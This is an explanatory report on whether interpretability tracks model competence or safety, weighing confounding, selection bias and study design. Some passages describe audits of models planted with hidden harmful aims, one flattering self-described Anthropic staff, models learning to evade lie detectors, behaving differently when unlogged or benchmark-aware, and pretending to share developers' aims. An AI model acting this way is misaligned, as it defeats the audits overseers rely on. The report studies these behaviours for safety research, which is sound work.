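Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful aim, and auditors find an alarming feature in half of them and in 5% of the harmless models. The first rate matches how often SAEs exposed the bias against AI regulation.

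| | Alarming feature found | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful models | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless models | 45 | 855 |

Before the audit, the chance that a model was harmful was 10%. If auditors find nothing, the chance falls to 5.5% (50 of 905 models), a reduction of less than half. Finding an alarming feature is more informative, because it raises the chance to 53% (50 of the 95 flagged models). If auditors could detect 99 of the 100 harmful models, the chance after a clean result would be about 0.1%. But they can measure their detection rate only on flaws they already know about, such as planted ones.

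Auditors can miss a harmful aim if the SAE did not capture it, or if the relevant features have harmless-sounding descriptions or are inactive on the prompts the auditors try. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find this behavior.

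Monitoring individual responses has the opposite problem when harmful ones are rare, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 1,000 of a million responses are lies. If the lie detector catches 600 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest responses, it will also raise 999 false alarms. The researchers found that catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of honest responses, which would be about 100,000 false alarms in this example. Training a model against a feature or detector can also make that feature or detector less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour.

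### Whether more interpretable models are safer

A model can be highly interpretable and still dangerous. For example, auditors might be able to read every step by which a model decides to misbehave when logging is off. Interpretability could still make such a model safer to use, because developers would be more likely to notice the problem and fix it before release. That benefit depends on what the developers do, so it wouldn't appear in a comparison of the models' own behaviour.

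*How to train your model organism* (2026) comes closest to a comparison across models. The researchers planted biases in models for medical use and measured how much several tools revealed about those biases. Among models with a gender bias, the internals of those that kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about the bias (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a racial bias, the internals of those that were more accurate at their task revealed more (0.49). The relationship between a model's quality and what its internals revealed therefore depended on the bias. Because every model was given a harmful bias, the study can't show whether the more readable ones were safer.

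### How much to rely on interpretability

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like a brain scan for AI that would reliably detect most problems in a model, and he hoped to have it by 2027. His best argument is that a model that hides its aims could pass any behavioural test, so developers need evidence that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it was told about a benchmark, which makes this concern more pressing.

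Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that trying to explain networks piece by piece is misguided. They compare networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. An explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave most of these interactions out. They prefer to study and control broader patterns of activity across many units. DeepMind's linear probe fits their view, since it recognised harmful requests without breaking the activations down into features. The toxic persona feature fits less clearly, because researchers found it with an SAE, but it is itself a direction across many units that affects behaviour broadly.

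Smith, Neel Nanda and their DeepMind colleagues take a more practical position. They argue that a tool should be judged by whether it does something useful better than simpler methods, and that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they win. They consider no single failure decisive, but the combined failures in steering and classification led them to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

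The disagreement is partly about what auditors need. SAE features can be useful clues even if most lead nowhere, because an auditor can follow up a clue by questioning the model, as the agent did with AI regulation. With Amodei's brain scan, auditors would also need to be able to trust a result that finds nothing, which requires a high detection rate for flaws that nobody has planted. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behaviour tests handle badly, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims.

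## Can common causes and selection explain the reported correlations?

Most of the evidence linking interpretability to competence or safety is correlational, and two properties can correlate without either affecting the other. A third factor may affect both, or the way researchers chose what to study may make unrelated properties look related.

### How a common cause produces a correlation

Suppose researchers train many agents to play a game, and more diverse training levels make agents both easier to interpret and better at generalising. Call diversity D, interpretability I and generalisation G. I and G each have a correlation of 0.7 with D, and neither affects the other. If these relationships are linear, I and G will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The partial correlation shows what remains when D is held fixed:

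partial correlation = (r_IG − r_ID × r_GD) / √((1 − r_ID²)(1 − r_GD²))

Each r is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The top of the fraction is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero. If the correlation between I and G were 0.60 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22, and something other than D would have to explain it. The CoinRun agents may be a real example of the zero case, since there was no sign that interpretability predicted generalisation among agents trained on the same number of levels.

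A correlation that comes from a common cause can still be useful for prediction. Someone who didn't know how diverse the training levels were could use interpretability to account for 24% of the variation in generalisation. But interpretability would no longer predict generalisation if all the agents had equally diverse training, or if developers made an agent more interpretable without making its training more diverse.

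A measure can also correlate with an outcome only because it tracks a setting that affects that outcome. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings that included depth, width and learning rate. They tested how well 40 measures predicted which networks would generalise better. They also considered a measure that depends on a network's depth but is otherwise random. Across all the networks, it would have a Kendall's τ of 0.362 with generalisation. When they compared only networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings, τ fell to 0.11. The remaining correlation must come from the comparisons in which depth varied. Wang and colleagues adapted this method for their 90 SAEs and found that the link between interpretability and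 steering was weakest among SAEs of equal sparsity.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that averaging over settings can hide failures. They tested 24 measures on thousands of networks and found that, for at least one change of settings, each measure always predicted the wrong direction of the effect on generalisation. A measure of interpretability might likewise predict generalisation well when network width varies but badly when training data vary, and its average would hide this.

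Holding a confounder fixed can reverse a comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that finds the name a sentence doesn't repeat, using thousands of defensible combinations of analysis settings. It then briefly described each circuit by its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two analyses gave different descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the real circuits seemed less consistent. But when only circuits of equal size were compared, the descriptions differed 27% of the time for real circuits and 42% for random ones. Random circuits had looked consistent overall because those with at least 1,000 connections touch every component of the model and so all get the same description.

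### Which common causes are plausible

Batch normalisation could be a common cause of higher accuracy and lower interpretability. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that adding it to AlexNet made the units significantly less interpretable, possibly because rescaling activations allows features to rotate away from the axes of single units during training. When Zhou and colleagues made this change, accuracy stayed about the same. But batch normalisation also lets developers train much deeper networks, which are often more accurate. A collection of old, shallow networks and newer, normalised ones could therefore show a negative correlation between accuracy and interpretability even if neither affects the other.

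Other settings could produce a positive correlation between interpretability and accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the class information in single units and lowered accuracy by 2%. Wider layers tend to have more interpretable units, and wider networks are often more accurate, although Zimmermann and colleagues warn that width may be confounded with a layer's depth. The correlation in any collection of networks therefore depends on which settings vary most within it.

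Differences in training time can make the correlation between interpretability and accuracy positive or negative, depending on the measure. In the Network Dissection experiments, units that detect objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, so accuracy and interpretability would rise together between very early snapshots and later ones. In Zimmermann and colleagues' ResNet-50, average interpretability fell after the first pass through the data while accuracy kept rising. Researchers who compare networks at different stages of training could therefore find a correlation that may not hold among fully trained networks.

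Within a single network, the best candidate is the simplicity of features. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a late layer of a ResNet50. They defined a feature's complexity by how early in the network a simple linear probe could read it:

complexity = 1 − (average, over layers, of the information a linear probe recovers about the feature)

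Simple features, such as detectors for grass, sky or lines, tended to appear early in training and to matter more for the network's decisions. If people also find simple features easier to describe, interpretable features will tend to matter more too.

This would not make the within-model claim false, because the claim is only that interpretable features contribute more to the output. But it would mean that interpretability does not predict importance among equally simple features, and that people are most likely to miss the complex features a network relies on. Simplicity and interpretability do differ, however, since the complex features included ear detectors, which people can easily name.

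Simplicity also affects how visible a feature is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones: the value of one entry, and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and had to report both, so both were equally important to the task. Yet the simpler feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters that depended entirely on the simpler feature.

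The gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first, so part of it comes from learning order. In other experiments, changing the architecture or task sometimes shrank or reversed the bias. Still, a method that extracts the largest patterns in a network's activations will often find simple features first, even if the network relies on the others just as much. *Representation biases* (2025) describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a system computes on encrypted data. The system's internal states would look meaningless even if every step of the computation were simple.

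### How selection creates a trade-off

Suppose there are 100 models. Half are accurate and half are interpretable, and the two properties are independent, so 25 models have both and 25 have neither. Nobody studies the 25 that have neither.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 25 | 25 |
| Uninterpretable | 25 | 25, never studied |

Of the 75 models that people study, 25 of the 50 interpretable ones are accurate, compared with all 25 uninterpretable ones. This is a correlation of −0.5, so interpretability seems to reduce accuracy, although the full set of models shows no relationship between the two. Statisticians call this collider bias. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) defines a collider as a variable that two others both affect. Here, interpretability and accuracy both affect whether anyone studies a model.

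Selecting models by accuracy alone would narrow the range of accuracy, which usually weakens any real correlation, but it wouldn't create a trade-off. A spurious trade-off arises when some inaccurate models stay in use because people find them easy to interpret. GoogLeNet is old and relatively inaccurate, but its reputation for being interpretable may be one reason researchers still include it. One such network hardly matters among the 835 that Zimmermann and colleagues compared, nearly all of which came from a single software library. It could matter more in the earlier comparison of nine.

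Choosing which features to display can make a relationship appear where there is none. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 10% are interpretable and 10% strongly affect the output, and the two properties are independent. About 100 features will have both. If a paper shows 20 of these, readers might conclude that interpretable features are more likely to affect the output strongly. To correct this impression, the paper would need to report that the rate is about 10% in both groups, with 100 such features among the 1,000 interpretable ones and 900 among the other 9,000.

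The choice of scoring method can also introduce selection. If researchers develop a method on one network and keep the version that gives the clearest results, similar networks may score well just because the method suits them. Zimmermann and colleagues largely avoided this by fitting only one number to human answers. But they took all their images from ImageNet, so a unit that responds to something rare in ImageNet could score badly even if people would understand it from other images.

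Selective publication can also inflate the reported correlations. In a comparison of 30 models, a correlation must be at least 0.36 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If researchers published only significant results from comparisons of this size, every published correlation would be at least that large, even if interpretability and performance were unrelated.

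### Noise, and conclusions drawn from averages

Unreliable scores make real correlations look weaker, especially when both measurements are noisy. If both have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3. Errors that affect both measurements can also create a correlation. For example, a bad description can lower a feature's scores for both interpretability and steering.

If a confounder is measured imprecisely, controlling for it also leaves some of the false correlation. In the example of the game-playing agents, suppose researchers can't measure diversity itself and instead use the number of training levels, which has a correlation of 0.8 with diversity. Interpretability and generalisation then each have a correlation of 0.56 with the number of levels. Controlling for that number reduces the correlation between interpretability and generalisation from 0.49 to about 0.26,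 not to zero, although neither affects the other. A correlation that remains after statistical controls may therefore be due only to imprecise measurement of the confounder.

Averaging can make a weak relationship look strong. Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between interpretability and the width of convolutional and linear layers, but they calculated it from five group averages. Suppose width accounts for 1% of the variation in interpretability among single units, which is a correlation of 0.1. If researchers average groups of 1,000 units with the same width, most of the other variation cancels out and the correlation rises to about 0.95. Both correlations can be correct, but the higher one would be almost useless for predicting whether a particular unit is interpretable.

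Comparing models can also lead to wrong conclusions about the features inside them. In this made-up example, each unit adds a fixed number of percentage points to its network's accuracy.

| Network | Interpretable units | Points from each | Other units | Points from each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.4 | 56% |
| B | 20 | 1.5 | 80 | 0.6 | 78% |

In both networks, each interpretable unit contributes more to accuracy than any uninterpretable unit does. But the network with fewer interpretable units is more accurate, so someone who saw only the totals might conclude that interpretable units reduce accuracy.

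### Why training for interpretability is not a clean experiment

Random assignment removes confounding. The difference between two groups of networks is the effect of the treatment plus whatever difference they would have had without it, and random assignment makes the second part zero on average. Researchers who add an interpretability term to the training of randomly chosen networks can therefore measure the effect of adding that term. To find the effect of interpretability itself, they have to separate it from everything else the term changes:

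change in accuracy = effect through interpretability + effects through sparsity, capacity and optimisation

If a training term that rewards interpretability lowers accuracy by 2 points, interpretability itself might raise accuracy by 1 point while the term's side effects lower it by 3, or interpretability might have no effect and the side effects might cause the whole drop. The experiments that rewarded class selectivity had such side effects, including units that no longer responded to any image.

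Jiang and colleagues give two more reasons to be careful about testing a property by adding a term for it to the training loss. The term can make training harder, so that the network never achieves the property. Ordinary training may also already encourage the property, in which case the term could make little difference even if the property matters. They therefore preferred to compare networks across many controlled settings, though they call this only a small step towards finding causes.

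Researchers can sometimes change a property of a trained model without changing its outputs. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss a formula that bounds a linear classifier's error using the size of its weights. Doubling all the weights raises the bound but leaves every answer the same, so weight size can't cause the errors, even if the two correlate in normally trained classifiers. Similarly, in some layers researchers can change how interpretable single units are by rotating the activations, without changing any output. The interpretability of single units in those layers therefore has no direct effect on the finished network's competence, and any correlation between the two must come from how training produced both. Interpretability could still affect later training, or whether people can find and fix the network's faults.

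### The case for falsifiable research

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition. Pictures and striking examples make people feel they understand a network, whether or not the pictures represent it well. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to random visual noise, but a method that generates the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it most.

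Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly led to a model's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. They looked convincing because people also pay attention to edges, but they contained little information about the network.

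Leavitt and Morcos's main recommendation is to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They show how to strengthen one step by step:

| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. |
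| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on directions that combine neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage. |

Nothing could disprove the very weak version, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The weak version is testable, but selective neurons could exist without mattering. The strong version predicts the location and size of the damage and includes a competing explanation.

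Even the strong version relies on ablation, which Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons. The strong version's prediction could also fail even if selectivity matters, because other neurons may duplicate the one removed.

Their argument has had some influence outside interpretability research. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) cites it. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. To meet it, developers must state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered their interpretation in advance.

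### Statistical tests and causal claims

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a huge number of locations without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems and recommends testing every finding against networks that can't have learned anything. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate:

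p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 randomised networks, p is below 0.05 only if the real network beats them all.

The paper applies this test to BERT, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer were much better than random guessing, but none were significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only on the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes that predicted the locations of places from their names did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the randomised ones. A failed test means that this evidence isn't enough to credit training with the information, not that the layer lacks it. For the film reviews,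 the trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a significant difference.

A statistic can give highly significant results without measuring what researchers intended. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) found that a statistic for locating social bias in attention heads depended mainly on which prompts the researchers used. Comparisons with randomised networks also can't help researchers choose between explanations that fit the real network equally well. In Mahale's study, the most common conclusion (41% of analyses) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late ones. Even after the most influential analysis choice was standardised, 59% of pairs still disagreed. The study covers only one task in one small model.

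Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, these are:

1. Association: do certain activations predict refusal?
2. Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
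3. Counterfactual: for a particular request that the model answered, would different activations have made it refuse?

A feature can predict a behavior without causing it. Activations that predict refusal, for example, may only reflect something in an earlier layer that affects both them and the refusal. Description scores are likewise evidence only of association. Ablation and steering can provide evidence of a causal effect, but only for the prompts and changes that researchers tried.

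Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This pilot study depends on how readers understand words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal. It therefore measures ambiguous wording better than false claims.

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability tools by whether they succeed at useful tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They cite SAE classifiers that do worse on text that differs from their training data. The two views are compatible in practice, because a test on a useful task can include new conditions and randomised networks.

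Preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and analysis plan before seeing the results, would reduce selective reporting. AI research venues don't require it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can easily try many versions until one works. The paper is responding to a common objection that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It adds that researchers can still explore as long as they label the work as exploratory. Preregistration doesn't prevent confounding, because researchers can register a confounded comparison and carry it out exactly as planned.

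### A study that could identify an effect

To test whether interpretability improves generalisation, researchers could randomly assign image classifiers to different treatments and to placebos with the same side effects. One group would train normally. A second would train with a reward for units that match human-labelled concepts, and its placebo group would train with the same reward for matching randomly shuffled labels. A fourth group would have few connections, selected during training, and its placebo group would have equally few, selected at random.

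Researchers would first check that each placebo group resembles its treatment group in sparsity, gradient size and ease of training but is less interpretable. They would need two quite different treatments because a placebo may not reproduce every side effect. The table shows made-up results under two explanations. Results are changes from normal training, and accuracy is measured on new kinds of images, in percentage points.

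| Training | Interpretability score | Accuracy if only interpretability matters | Accuracy if only side effects matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real concepts | +0.20 | +2 | +2 |
| Shuffled concepts | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Few connections, learned | +0.10 | +1 | −1 |
| Few connections, random | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If interpretability matters, subtracting each placebo's result from its treatment's result leaves gains of 2 points and 1 point, which is 10 points per unit of interpretability for both treatments. If only side effects matter, both differences are zero. If one treatment beat its placebo and the other did not, the likelier explanation would be a side effect that was missing from the placebo.

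Each treatment should cover the main candidate common causes. Three levels of data diversity, two widths, two depths, and training with or without batch normalisation give 24 combinations. With three networks per combination, each of the five groups would have 72 networks. The total of 360 is far fewer than Jiang and colleagues trained. If accuracy varies by about 1 point between networks with the same settings, detecting a difference of half a point 80% of the time takes about 64 networks per group. Researchers would save every network at several stages to separate the effects of training time. They would also keep the networks that trained badly, because dropping them would reintroduce selection.

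People who don't know how a network was trained would score randomly chosen features, using several draws of example images. The images used for scoring should differ from those used to measure accuracy, so the two measurements don't share errors. In the CoinRun study, raters stopped once the trend seemed clear, which makes it more likely that the trend arose by chance. Methods like those in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) would avoid this problem because they remain valid whenever researchers choose to stop.

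The researchers would register in advance what result would count against the hypothesis, such as a gain of less than half a point for each 0.1 of interpretability. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, provides a precedent. It lists every registered prediction, including the failed ones, and reserves some trained models that nobody has examined for a later replication. Following Dziugaite and colleagues, the researchers should also report results for every combination of settings, because a good average can hide a combination in which interpretability does harm.

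Researchers could use the same networks to test the within-model claim. They would pair interpretable features with uninterpretable ones from the same layer that are equally simple and active, then remove them one at a time and in groups. If removing the interpretable features still did more damage, differences in simplicity and activity couldn't be the reason.

A test of safety would need to measure different outcomes, such as how often models follow a harmful hidden rule and how often auditors discover it. Researchers should record these separately, because interpretability could help auditors without making the models behave any better. Results from small classifiers can't settle the question for large language models, but repeating the study at several sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale.
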